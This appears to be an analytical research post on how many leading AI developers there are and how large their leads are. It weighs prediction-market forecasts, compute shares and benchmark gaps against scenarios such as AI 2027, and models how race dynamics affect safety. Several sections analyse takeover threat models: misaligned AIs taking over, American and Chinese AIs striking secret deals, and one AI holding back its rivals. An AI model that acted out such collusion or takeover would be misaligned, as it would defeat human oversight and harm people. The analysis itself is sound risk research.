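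If both prices are right, there's at least a 27% chance that another company announces AGI before 2030 and OpenAI doesn't. The prices can't show which company would be first if several made announcements. A company could also announce AGI early for publicity, or avoid the term for legal or political reasons, regardless of what its AI can do.

### The effective number of candidates

A single figure can summarise how widely a forecast spreads its probability. The effective number of candidates is one divided by the sum of the squared probabilities:

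N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

N is 4 if four candidates have 25% each, and 1 if one candidate is certain to win. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how concentrated an industry is, but with market shares instead of probabilities.

In June 2026, Metaculus gave Alphabet 33.1%, Anthropic 26.4%, OpenAI 21.6% and Other 10.5%. The squares of these probabilities add up to 0.237. Two more options share the remaining 8.4%. If it is split evenly between them, the sum rises to 0.240 and N is about 4.2. If one of them gets all of it, N is 4.1.

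The 2025 forecast gives about 4.5 if three remaining options share the 26% evenly, but the split may have been uneven. Metaculus lists the leading options first, so none of them should have had more than Anthropic's 18.2%. The most uneven split within that limit gives 4.2, so the apparent fall from 4.5 to 4.2 might not be real.

The formula treats "Other" as one candidate, which causes a smaller problem. If the 10.5% for "Other" in June 2026 were split among hundreds of tiny candidates, N would be 4.4. Manifold's prices, rescaled to add up to 100%, give an N of 5.2 for April 2025 and 5.4 for November.

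### Why this isn't a count of leading developers

Two forecasters can give the same probabilities for who builds AGI first while expecting different numbers of leading developers. Suppose one is sure that a single company will be two years ahead of everyone else when it builds AGI, but has no idea which of four companies it will be. The other is sure that the same four companies will be level and that luck will decide which finishes a few days early. Both should give each company 25%, and N is 4 for both, even though the first expects one leading developer and the second expects four.

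N can also be too low. If one of two companies reliably stays two weeks ahead, a forecaster might give it a 95% chance of being first, which makes N about 1.1. Both companies could still affect the outcome unless takeoff were extremely short.

Averaging a crowd's forecasts can also cause confusion, because the average can suggest uncertainty that no individual forecaster has. If forecasters were split evenly among four companies and each was certain of their choice, the average would again be 25% per company.

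In real forecasts too, N can differ when the number of leading developers is the same. In June 2026, Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* had Anthropic at 67%, Google at 15%, OpenAI at 11% and xAI at 2.5%. This gives an N of about 2.1, half of Metaculus' figure for the same month. Polymarket's traders had less to be unsure about because they only had to look six months ahead, at models that people could compare in public.

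A change of favourite is probably better evidence of a close race than the odds on any one day, because a company with a large lead should be hard to displace. In late 2025, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets*, bettors favoured Google to win the AI race in 2026. By June 2026, Polymarket traders strongly favoured Anthropic to have the best model at the end of the year. But these markets follow released models, so a company with a much better unreleased model could be far ahead without moving the odds.

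### Dominance, mergers and governments

Some questions are more directly about concentration. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world economy?* (2024) had a forecast of 7% in December 2024, 3% in July 2025, 6% in November 2025 and 5% in June 2026. The forecast for a related question, *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024), fell from 6% in November 2025 to 5% in June 2026.

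The forecasters don't expect one company to end up running the world, but that doesn't mean they expect several leading developers when AGI arrives. A company could reach AGI a year ahead of its rivals and then lose its advantage because they caught up or a government took charge. If a government dominated the economy with the company's AI, the answer to the forecasting question would presumably still be no.

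The question also belongs to the Metaculus series *Five Years After AGI* (2024), whose questions assume, unless otherwise stated, that AGI doesn't cause human extinction. This excludes the race ending of AI 2027. The exclusion makes little difference to the forecasters, who put extinction within five years of AGI at 1%, but the 5% is little reassurance to somebody who thinks a one-system takeover is likely.

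Another Metaculus forecast may be more informative, though it doesn't mention companies. Its forecasters expect 28 months between the first weak AGI and the first superintelligence, with a range of about 8 to 117 months. At the middle estimate, a developer six months behind would have its own weak AGI 22 months before the leader had superintelligence, so several developers could matter. At the low end, the developers nine months behind in AI 2027 would reach weak AGI only after the leader had superintelligence.

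A Metaculus question on whether the first AGI would come from a nationalised organisation stood at 12% in December 2024. A similar question about a government project stood at 10% in late 2024 and 11% in July 2026. The figure for a for-profit corporation was 87%. These are separate yes-or-no questions, so their probabilities needn't add up to 100%. With MaxR's question about universities at 4%, the figures for universities, companies, governments and non-profits totalled 113% in late 2024.

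Oddly, the middle estimate for the launch of a Manhattan or Apollo project for AGI was February 2028, almost three years before the November 2030 estimate for the first general AI. Perhaps forecasters expect such a project to fund companies without absorbing them, or to start too late to win. Someone who shared Aschenbrenner's view that the leading labs will merge into one government project would probably give a figure far above 11%.

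A government could also take over a company without building the first AGI. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 20% chance that the US government would take control of an American AI company or project before 2029. That December, traders on Manifold's *Will any two top AI labs merge by EOY 2027?* put the chance of a merger among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta at 9%, though only 12 people had traded on it. Around the same time, Polymarket traders put the chance that someone would buy Anthropic in the next couple of years at 36%. If the buyer were a company outside those five, the number of leading developers wouldn't fall.

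### Small crowds and distant dates

The Metaculus question on the first AGI may stay open until the end of 2075. It should resolve much sooner if AGI arrives when most forecasters expect, but a forecaster could wait 50 years for a score. Metaculus also scores the forecasts standing at one chosen moment, which for this question was four days after it opened. Forecasters therefore have little to gain from updating their estimates every month.

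By July 2026, about 1,900 people had forecast the date of the first general AI, but only 98 had forecast its developer. Between the two snapshots above, 17 people joined the original 61, so changes in the percentages may partly reflect who joined. The forecasters may also overlook the same things, since people who enjoy forecasting AGI tend to read the same blogs.

In real-money prediction markets, most of the money goes to questions that resolve soon. The Information reported nearly $10 million in bets on OpenAI's latest model. Polymarket's market on the best model at the end of 2026 had attracted $11,618 by June, including $726 on Google, so a single trader could probably have moved Google's price substantially. AI companies' employees know the most about unreleased models, but the companies are trying to stop them from betting with confidential information. This is fair to other traders,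 but it makes prices less informative about leads that outsiders can't see.

Manifold advertises that its forecasts are very well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration can only be measured on questions that have already resolved. The question of who builds AGI first has not resolved and will resolve only once, so nobody has a track record on it.

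### Asking for the count

dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred (2023), in *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?*, asked for a count directly. In November 2025 the middle answer was six, and Metaculus showed a range of about five to eight. This is the right kind of question, but the answer depends heavily on the definition of a frontier lab. By the April 2023 list, there were four frontier labs and at least four more that needed only about ten times the compute.

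Other questions allow several correct answers. In Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?*, each company has its own yes-or-no contract, and the prices add up to the expected number of companies that will reach the top of a public leaderboard. In May 2026, the prices for the 14 companies listed added up to 250%, or 2.5 companies. Anthropic wasn't listed, presumably because it had already been first.

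However, 11 of the 14 companies had prices of 15% or less and contributed a total of 1.1 of the 2.5. Alibaba was at 9% although nobody had traded its contract. The sum also counts companies that lead one after another, which is different from being close together at the same time.

Forecasts of new entrants provide a little evidence about how many leading developers there will be. The Metaculus question *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024) counts labs that become leading within two years of their founding. In November 2025, forecasters considered two or three the most likely answer, at 45%. By June 2026, they considered none or one most likely, at 50%.

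In autumn 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated when six well-funded startups would first have a frontier model. Its report, *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, puts Safe Superintelligence first, in April 2031, and AMI Labs last, in June 2039. FutureSearch expects OpenAI or Anthropic to have built superintelligence before any of the six has anything serious. It defines a frontier model as one in the top five of a recognised index, or of similar standing if unreleased. This definition works for estimating when a startup will reach the frontier, but it can't be used to count the leading developers, because an index has a top five however far apart the models are.

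A better question would fix a gap in time and ask how many organisations fall inside it:

**How many organisations will have AGI three months after the first one does?**

1. An organisation has AGI from the day its best AI, released or not, could pass a fixed test, such as Manifold's 95% of remote jobs. A panel of judges sets the date and may use internal records that come out later.
2. Organisations under common control count as one. A merger would lower the count, but a 5% government stake in each company wouldn't.
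3. An organisation with a stolen or downloaded model counts only if it has the staff and compute to develop the model further.
4. The options are one, two, three, four, five, and six or more.
5. The same forecasters answer again for gaps of one month and nine months.
6. The question is void if nobody has AGI by 2040.

The two forecasters who gave every company 25% would now give different answers, one and four. AI 2027 implies roughly one organisation within one month of the leader and two within three months, because DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain in the summer of 2027. Veld's story would imply three within one month if its initial gaps lasted, though OpenBrain pulls away in the plot. The question would also need no special rule for ties.

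The third rule is the most debatable. Without it, every customer who downloaded an open-weight AGI would count as a developer. But the rule would probably also exclude the governments that run Agent-4 in Veld's story, even though they change the outcome a lot. A separate question on how many governments have access to AGI might cover them better.

Forecasters would still wait years for the answer, so the platform could add a version that resolves every December: how many organisations have a public model at least as good as the best one available three months earlier? This version would miss unreleased models, but its yearly scores would show, before the main question resolved, which forecasters were good at judging the gaps between developers.

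## How the assumed gaps compare with measured ones

Outsiders can't directly see how far one AI developer is ahead of another. They can estimate how many chips each developer uses, and they can test the models it has released. Neither method covers unreleased models.

### Who uses the compute

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much compute five large American developers had for research, training and serving customers.

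| Developer | End of 2024 (H100-equivalents) | End of 2025 | 90% range for 2025 | Share of world AI compute, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta's AI lab | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
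| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 4% |

The shares in the last column assume that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide. That figure comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which in May put OpenAI's share at 10–15% and concluded that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The September estimates for the five add up to 38%. If new chips take six months to start running instead of three, the world total falls to 12 million and the five developers' share rises to about half, although the estimates for Google and Meta would also fall.

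The figure for Anthropic is uncertain. It relies on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of datacenters, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. Cheaper chips and a surge in spending late in the year might explain the difference, or OpenAI might have overestimated Anthropic's capacity.

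AI 2027 gives its leading company 20% of the world's compute in August 2027. No company was close to that share at the end of 2025, but OpenAI could reach it by then. In one of Epoch AI's illustrations, the leading companies quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. At those rates, OpenAI would have 18–23% by August 2027, depending on which world total is right.

The compute estimates give less support to the idea of a single leader. DeepMind had about nine tenths of OpenAI's compute, and the ranges overlap so much that DeepMind may have had more. If speed of progress were proportional to compute, a company with nine tenths as much would fall only about a month behind in a year. By the same rule, Anthropic should have fallen almost four months behind OpenAI, yet in November 2026 it had the top model on two independent indices. Anthropic has also been catching up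 in compute. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, and reports that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and their share had been falling. Together they owned about a million H100-equivalents, less than OpenAI alone used. AI 2027 gives China 10% in August 2027, and its compute supplement projects 12% by the end of that year. To match the scenario, China's share would have to double, and almost all of it would have to go to one company.

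The 5% figure leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Smuggling on that scale wouldn't change the figure much, since another 100,000 H100s would add only half a percentage point, but rented compute could add more.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give figures closer to AI 2027's. They report that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States, compared with 10% and 70% in the scenario. But they count compute by where the chips are, while the scenario divides it among companies.

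### Owners can change who uses their chips

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, far more than DeepMind used. It rents much of what DeepMind doesn't use to cloud customers, including Anthropic. If Google had given DeepMind every chip it had running, DeepMind would have had about twice as much compute as OpenAI. Google would have had to take compute away from many customers, including those paying for Gemini models, but no AI company that rents its chips from others could do anything similar.

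Chips can also move from followers to leaders without a merger. In May 2026 SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 datacenter and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. It then agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google from October. Lifland had suggested something similar, that a leader might buy chips from companies with worse AI. SpaceX kept most of its compute, though, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents left for its own lab in mid-2026.

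### Three companies close together

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge in its Intelligence Index. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks on a different scale. The October scores on Epoch AI's index come from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The November scores come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and its page on *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

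| Best public model | Epoch Capabilities Index, October 2026 | Intelligence Index, 27 October | Intelligence Index, mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 169 | 58 | 65 |
| OpenAI | 169 | 57 | 62 |
| Google | 166 | 50 | 60 |

One way to convert such scores into a time gap is to find the first day a competitor's model scored at least as high. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Eight days later, OpenAI and Google each had a model that beat every earlier score on the Intelligence Index except Fable 5.2's, so by this method both were about a week behind.

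That makes the race look closer than it was, because Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above the previous record. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed by an average of eight points, or four months, in 2026. At that rate, five points correspond to about two and a half months. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) names those two models as the best on the index, so OpenAI was probably no more than two and a half months behind. Google was probably behind by a similar amount, since its Gemini 4 Carbon narrowly beat Anthropic's previous best model on the Intelligence Index.

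Google's position also shows how quickly these gaps can change. In early September its latest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 157 on Epoch AI's index, while Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166, a lead of four or five months. On 13 October Google released Gemini 4 Argon, which also scored 166. Google's gap was within AI 2027's range of three to nine months in September and outside it six weeks later.

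Even the order of the companies depends on the test. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found OpenAI's model ahead of Fable 5.1 in mathematics and behind it in software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of commercially valuable work but describes it as bad at software engineering. In October, five companies each had the top model on at least one of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index. For a scenario about automated AI research, a lead in coding or experiment design matters more than a lead in reading documents, but an overall score can hide which kind of lead a company has.

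Meta and xAI were further back. On 27 October neither had a model that scored above 50 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 58 for the leader, though Meta had the best score on one of the nine tests. These scores aren't enough to estimate their lag in months, but it may well fall within AI 2027's range.

### How far China trails

The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so they are a convenient way to measure the gap between the US and China. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them with the best public closed models. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

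Kimi's lag behind Fable 5.1 was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grew to 93 days because 29 more days passed, with no change to either model. Artificial Analysis had tested Kimi by 27 October, 56 days after Fable 5.1 came out, so Moonshot had finished the model before it published the weights.

Other measures mostly give longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of tasks models can complete, and the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks.

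| Source | What it measures | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General capability, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

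The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that some open-weight models do better on tests their developers have seen than on new problems. The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader also grew, from 3 points to 12, when Artificial Analysis replaced several of its tests in October and began to rely mostly on private questions or answers. Some of that increase may come from the new subjects tested.

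These lags may still overstate China's disadvantage, because a Chinese company can have a better model whose weights it hasn't published. By Raschka's method, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind OpenAI, which lends some support to AI 2027's argument that the lag was more than a month.

### What the companies haven't released

The gaps between public models match the gaps between private ones if every company waits equally long before releasing a model. But if one company waits three months and another waits two weeks, and both release on the same day, the first company had its model two and a half months earlier. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September, two weeks before the public got it, and must have had it for some time before that. Google's best public model looked four or five months behind in September, but the company was probably much closer in private.

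In October 2026, outsiders got a rare look at two companies' unreleased models. Both models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a computer science conjecture that every algorithm for a logic problem called 3-SAT needs exponentially more time as the problem grows. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October, according to *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (The New York Times, 2026).

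Anthropic's date is for the discovery and OpenAI's is for publication, so the ten days between them don't measure a lead, and OpenAI's model might have found its proof first. Anthropic's model didn't get the result from OpenAI's announcement, which came later, though researchers at either company could have heard rumours that the problem was within reach.

The coincidence is some evidence against a large hidden lead. A company six months ahead would probably have reported solving the problem well before the other, unless it hadn't tried or had kept quiet. If a gap of under a month and a gap of six months seemed equally likely beforehand, and the coincidence had a 40% chance of happening with the small gap and a 10% chance with the large one, the small gap would now be 80% likely.

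That estimate is probably too confident, since people noticed this problem because both companies had solved it. If the coincidence is only twice as likely with a small gap as with a large one, the probability of a small gap is 67%. Solving the same problem also shows only that both models were good enough to solve it, and one may have needed far fewer attempts. A result about 3-SAT doesn't show which company's AI is better at choosing experiments, or how far behind Google was.

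### The AI Futures Project grades its own predictions

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that the race between American companies looked closer than they had predicted, "more like a 0-2 month lead". That whole range is below the range assumed in AI 2027.

They gave no method for this estimate and didn't name the leading company. One reader objected that it no longer made sense to call any company the leader, because the companies had specialized and were ahead in different areas. Results from later in 2026 support this objection, though Fable 5.2 came close to an overall lead.

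The project did better on compute, where it found growth mostly on pace. Assuming steady growth, Dean's projection implied about 19 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then. The largest training run may have been an exception. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no company had trained a model substantially larger than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

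The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, found that quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. AI's speedup of AI research was also behind schedule, mainly because the project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. If takeoff were slower in the same proportion, the nine months between OpenBrain's superhuman coder and its superintelligence would become about fourteen, and a rival six months behind would get much further before OpenBrain reached superintelligence.

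### Which assumptions fit so far

| Assumption | Evidence to December 2026 | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027: American rivals 3–9 months behind | OpenAI and Google probably within 2.5 months of Anthropic | Too long for the closest rivals |
| Veld: two American rivals 1 month behind | The same | Good |
| AI 2027: DeepCent about 6 months behind in mid-2026 | Open-weight models 3–7 months behind on most measures | Plausible |
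| Aschenbrenner: two or three leading players | Three American companies | Good |
| Aschenbrenner: open models a couple of years behind | 10 months at most | Much too long |
| CFG: a clear front-runner, at least a year ahead | No such company | Poor |

Veld's starting point matches the measured gaps most closely, and it also has the right number of American companies. Harms's prediction that the trailing companies would be less than two months behind in January 2027 also looks reasonable, at least for OpenAI and Google. A single-leader scenario that started today would need to include a reason for the leader's head start.

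All of this evidence comes from a period when people still did much of AI research. It can show that the leaders are starting close together, but one would also expect a close start if a small lead were about to compound. Automation may already be further along than the 2025 figures suggest. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month.

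Fable 5.2 also scored higher than Epoch AI's trend predicted. This might be an early sign that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but as Bogaart and colleagues point out, it is one data point. How long Anthropic's rivals take to match the score will be more informative. Google took six weeks to match Fable 5.1's score of 166. If it took three months to reach 174, and longer still to match Anthropic's next record, Anthropic's lead would be growing in months as well as in capability.

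## Which conclusions depend on the number of developers

This table sorts the main cases' conclusions by whether they would survive a different number of developers or a different lead.

| Case | Number and lead assumed | Support | Conclusions that survive a change | Conclusions that don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | One US leader, US rivals 3–9 months behind | Argued, in a footnote | American and Chinese AIs could make a secret deal | One committee's vote settles the outcome |
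| Veld's variant for the AI Futures Project | Three US companies a month apart | Argued, partly tested | Misaligned AIs could bargain with an aligned one | The US can shut down Agent-4 and still have a comparable AI |
| Situational Awareness | Two or three US labs, then one, with a lead over China of up to two years | Merger stated | Labs need government help against spies | A lead over China gives time for safety |
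| The Sable story | One AI, with rivals at least five months behind | Stated | People lose if every AI is misaligned | One AI can hold back all its rivals |
| Critch's production web | Many automated firms, any number of AI developers | Stated | Firms that don't automate fall behind | No supplier can refuse to serve the web |
| Gradual Disempowerment | Many AI systems, any number of developers | Stated | People lose their jobs and influence | Anyone who keeps humans in charge loses out |
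| CFG and UK scenario sets | From one dominant company to many | Varied along with other assumptions | Nobody can recall published weights | Governments can't control the dominant companies |
| Plan A | Several companies in several countries, nearly level | Argued | A slower pace gives time for alignment research | Two sides can deter cheating by threatening each other's datacenters |

None of these works varies the number of developers while holding everything else fixed. The last two columns are therefore inferences about how each story or plan would go with a different number of developers or a different lead, and a reader could reasonably dispute some of the entries.

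### Misaligned AI takes over

Conclusions about the risk from misaligned AI depend on the number of leading developers and on how far the first is ahead of the others. Each additional developer might build a misaligned AI, but it might also build an AI that could stop one. The size of the lead determines whether that second AI is capable enough to do so.

The number can also change how careful each developer is. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this with a race in which teams get ahead by skimping on safety. The rules are simple:

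1. Each of n teams has a random skill level between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
5. A team gets 1 point for winning with a safe AI, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins with a safe AI.

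e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ determines how much skill matters. If µ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains one point in a race where skill can differ by ten points, so it has little reason to drop them. If µ is close to 0, skill hardly matters, and every team drops all its precautions.

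If no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, all teams choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so it gains εse/µ. It also loses ε/n, because its AI is slightly more dangerous if it wins. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, every team chooses total safety and there is no risk.

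Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which teams know their own skill or everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | µ = 1, e = 1: nobody knows any skill | µ = 1, e = 1: teams know their own skill, or everyone's | µ = 4, e = 0.5: nobody knows any skill | µ = 4, e = 0.5: teams know their own skill | µ = 4, e = 0.5: teams know everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
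| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 0% | 3% | 17% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 0% | 4% | 27% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 20% | 34% | 44% |

In the fierce race on the left, where skill matters little, every extra team raises the risk. In the milder race on the right, five teams are slightly safer than two if teams know only their own skill. Only unskilled teams take risks in that case, and with more teams, the winner is less likely to be unskilled. But ten teams are much more dangerous than two, because with that many competitors even fairly skilled teams take risks.

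In the model, when every team's skill is public, the best team sets its safety level at its lead over the second-best team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the runner-up gains nothing by taking more risks. With more teams, the lead is usually smaller, so the winner sets a lower safety level.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) calculates each firm's expected score in the public version of the model. In the fierce race, this score is the firm's 1/n chance of winning times the chance that the winner's AI is safe, which is about 0.17 with two firms and 0.03 with five. If every firm chose total safety, the scores would be 0.5 and 0.2. All the firms would therefore gain from a binding safety agreement, and they would gain proportionally more with five firms than with two.

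### What later models change

The original model makes extreme assumptions: the smallest advantage guarantees victory, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and a team that puts enough effort into safety always builds a safe AI. The risk is therefore zero when there is only one team. In AI 2027, by contrast, OpenBrain builds a misaligned AI even though it has no close American rival.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* relaxes the first assumption and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning. It also finds that information about rivals can lower the risk or raise it, because states compete less when they discover they are far apart and harder when they discover they are close. Public benchmarks may therefore have made the race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google more dangerous by showing how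 close those companies are.

Adding developers usually raises risk in more recent models too, but the reasons differ between models. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) divide a fixed pool of resources among firms. As the number of firms grows, they put more of the pool into speed and less into safety. Above a certain number, the firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good, because they would suffer from a rival's disaster even if they dropped out.

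*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives each lab its own compute instead. The chance of a catastrophe during takeoff is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. The figure stops rising because, with four labs, each already puts everything into research except a fixed 5% for safety. The 75% is an input taken from the AI Futures Project, so the model isn't evidence for it. The model estimates how much the risk changes when a lab joins or leaves.

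In some models, other features of the race matter more than the number of developers. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are similar, but may also wait too long because they hope to learn from a rival's experiments. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competing states, if the weaker state is far less capable or only moderately hostile, it doesn't use a risky technology before catching up.

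There is also a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a two-player race, and falling behind led them to choose unsafe development more often. If companies behave similarly, a follower could be more dangerous when it is six months behind than when it is one month behind. The larger gap should have the opposite effect on the leader, which has more time to be careful. But volunteers in a short game don't have boards, safety teams or lawyers, so the result may not carry over to companies.

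### Why more developers might lower the risk

In the original model, only the winner's AI matters. The number of teams makes less difference if several AIs arrive at about the same time and one aligned AI is enough to protect people from the others. In the fierce race where no team knows its own skill or anyone else's, each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of building an aligned AI. The chance that at least one AI is aligned is 75% with two teams and 65% (1 − 0.9^10) with ten. The chance that the winner's AI is aligned falls much further, from 50% to 10%.

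If a single misaligned AI is enough to cause a disaster, every AI has to be aligned to avoid one. The chance of that is 25% with two teams and practically zero with ten. The disagreement about whether having more developers is safer is therefore largely about whether it is easier to attack or to defend with advanced AI.

These figures assume that teams succeed or fail independently and don't become more careless because another team might save them. Both assumptions probably make the 65% too high.

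Competition can also reward safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and writes that other companies become much more interested in the practice once a few people have done this. Amodei has an obvious interest in this story, and acknowledges that commercial competition also pushes companies away from safety. Still, the account is a reason to prefer two or three developers to one, because a company with no rivals can't lose staff to a more careful competitor.

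Close rivals bring more outside scrutiny as well, since they tend to release their AIs earlier. A government with several suppliers can also stop using one it distrusts. In the fierce public race, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 67% to 83%, so scrutiny and checks would have to remove a fifth of the risk with five teams to bring it back to the level with two. This seems achievable if the extra companies make the public much better informed, but outsiders would probably learn little more if the number rose from five to ten.

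### A leader can afford to slow down

This conclusion depends most directly on the size of the leader's lead. The number of developers matters mainly because more rivals usually mean a smaller lead. Compute shares matter too, because a leader with more chips can recover some of the time it gives up.

Suppose a leader has n rivals, and each rival's lag is independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12 months. The chance that all of them are more than x months behind is (1 − x/12)^n. Integrating this from x = 0 to 12 gives an average lead of 12/(n + 1) months over the nearest rival.

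| Rivals | Average lead | Chance of at least 3 months | Chance of at least 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 4 months | 56% | 25% |
| 3 | 3 months | 42% | 13% |
| 5 | 2 months | 24% | 3% |
| 9 | 1.2 months | 8% | 0.2% |

The first few rivals make the biggest difference. Going from one rival to three costs the leader three months on average, while going from five to nine costs it less than one. A leader that wants to stop for six months to investigate a suspicious AI has an even chance of staying ahead of one rival and almost no chance with five. (The average gap between the top two teams in *Racing to the Precipice* has the same form, µ/(n + 1), but n there includes the leader.)

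Real lags aren't independent. If all the rivals relied on the same chips and published research, the same problems might hold them up and leave them equally far behind. If they were always equally far behind, the average lead would be six months however many rivals there were. If they were equally far behind half the time and their lags were independent the other half, a leader with five rivals would have an average lead of four months instead of two.

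Rivals that copy the leader shorten its lead instead, because their progress is tied to the leader's. If leaks and imitation kept every rival within four months of the leader, the average lead would be two months with one rival and one month with three. Correlated progress can therefore lengthen or shorten the lead, depending on whether each rival's progress tracks that of the other rivals or that of the leader.

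In November 2026, two of Anthropic's four main American rivals were probably within about two and a half months of it. If lags were independent and spread evenly over a year, at least two of four rivals would be that close about 19% of the time. This is weak evidence that the example overstates the leader's lead.

Whether a developer slows down also depends on how it expects the race to end. According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), if a single AI will end up deciding everything, the best strategy seems to be getting there first while giving up only as much safety as winning requires. A developer that expected several AIs to share power would have less reason to risk so much to be first. The assumption of a single leader could therefore help cause such a race.

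A leading company can test whether its rivals would slow down without giving up its whole lead. Irving (2026) suggests in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company stop its capability research, move staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. A company three months ahead would lose at most a third of its lead in a one-month trial. But such a trial is more likely to work when there are few rivals. If each rival independently had a 70% chance of following, there would be a 49% chance that two rivals both followed, but only a 4% chance that nine all did.

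### A small group of people gains lasting power

The number of developers before AGI matters less here than mergers, because the outcome depends on how many independent organisations are left at the end. If a government takes over the companies, one group of officials gains power whether there were five companies or one. The size of the lead affects whether that power lasts, since a group that is six months ahead has to use its advantage before others catch up.

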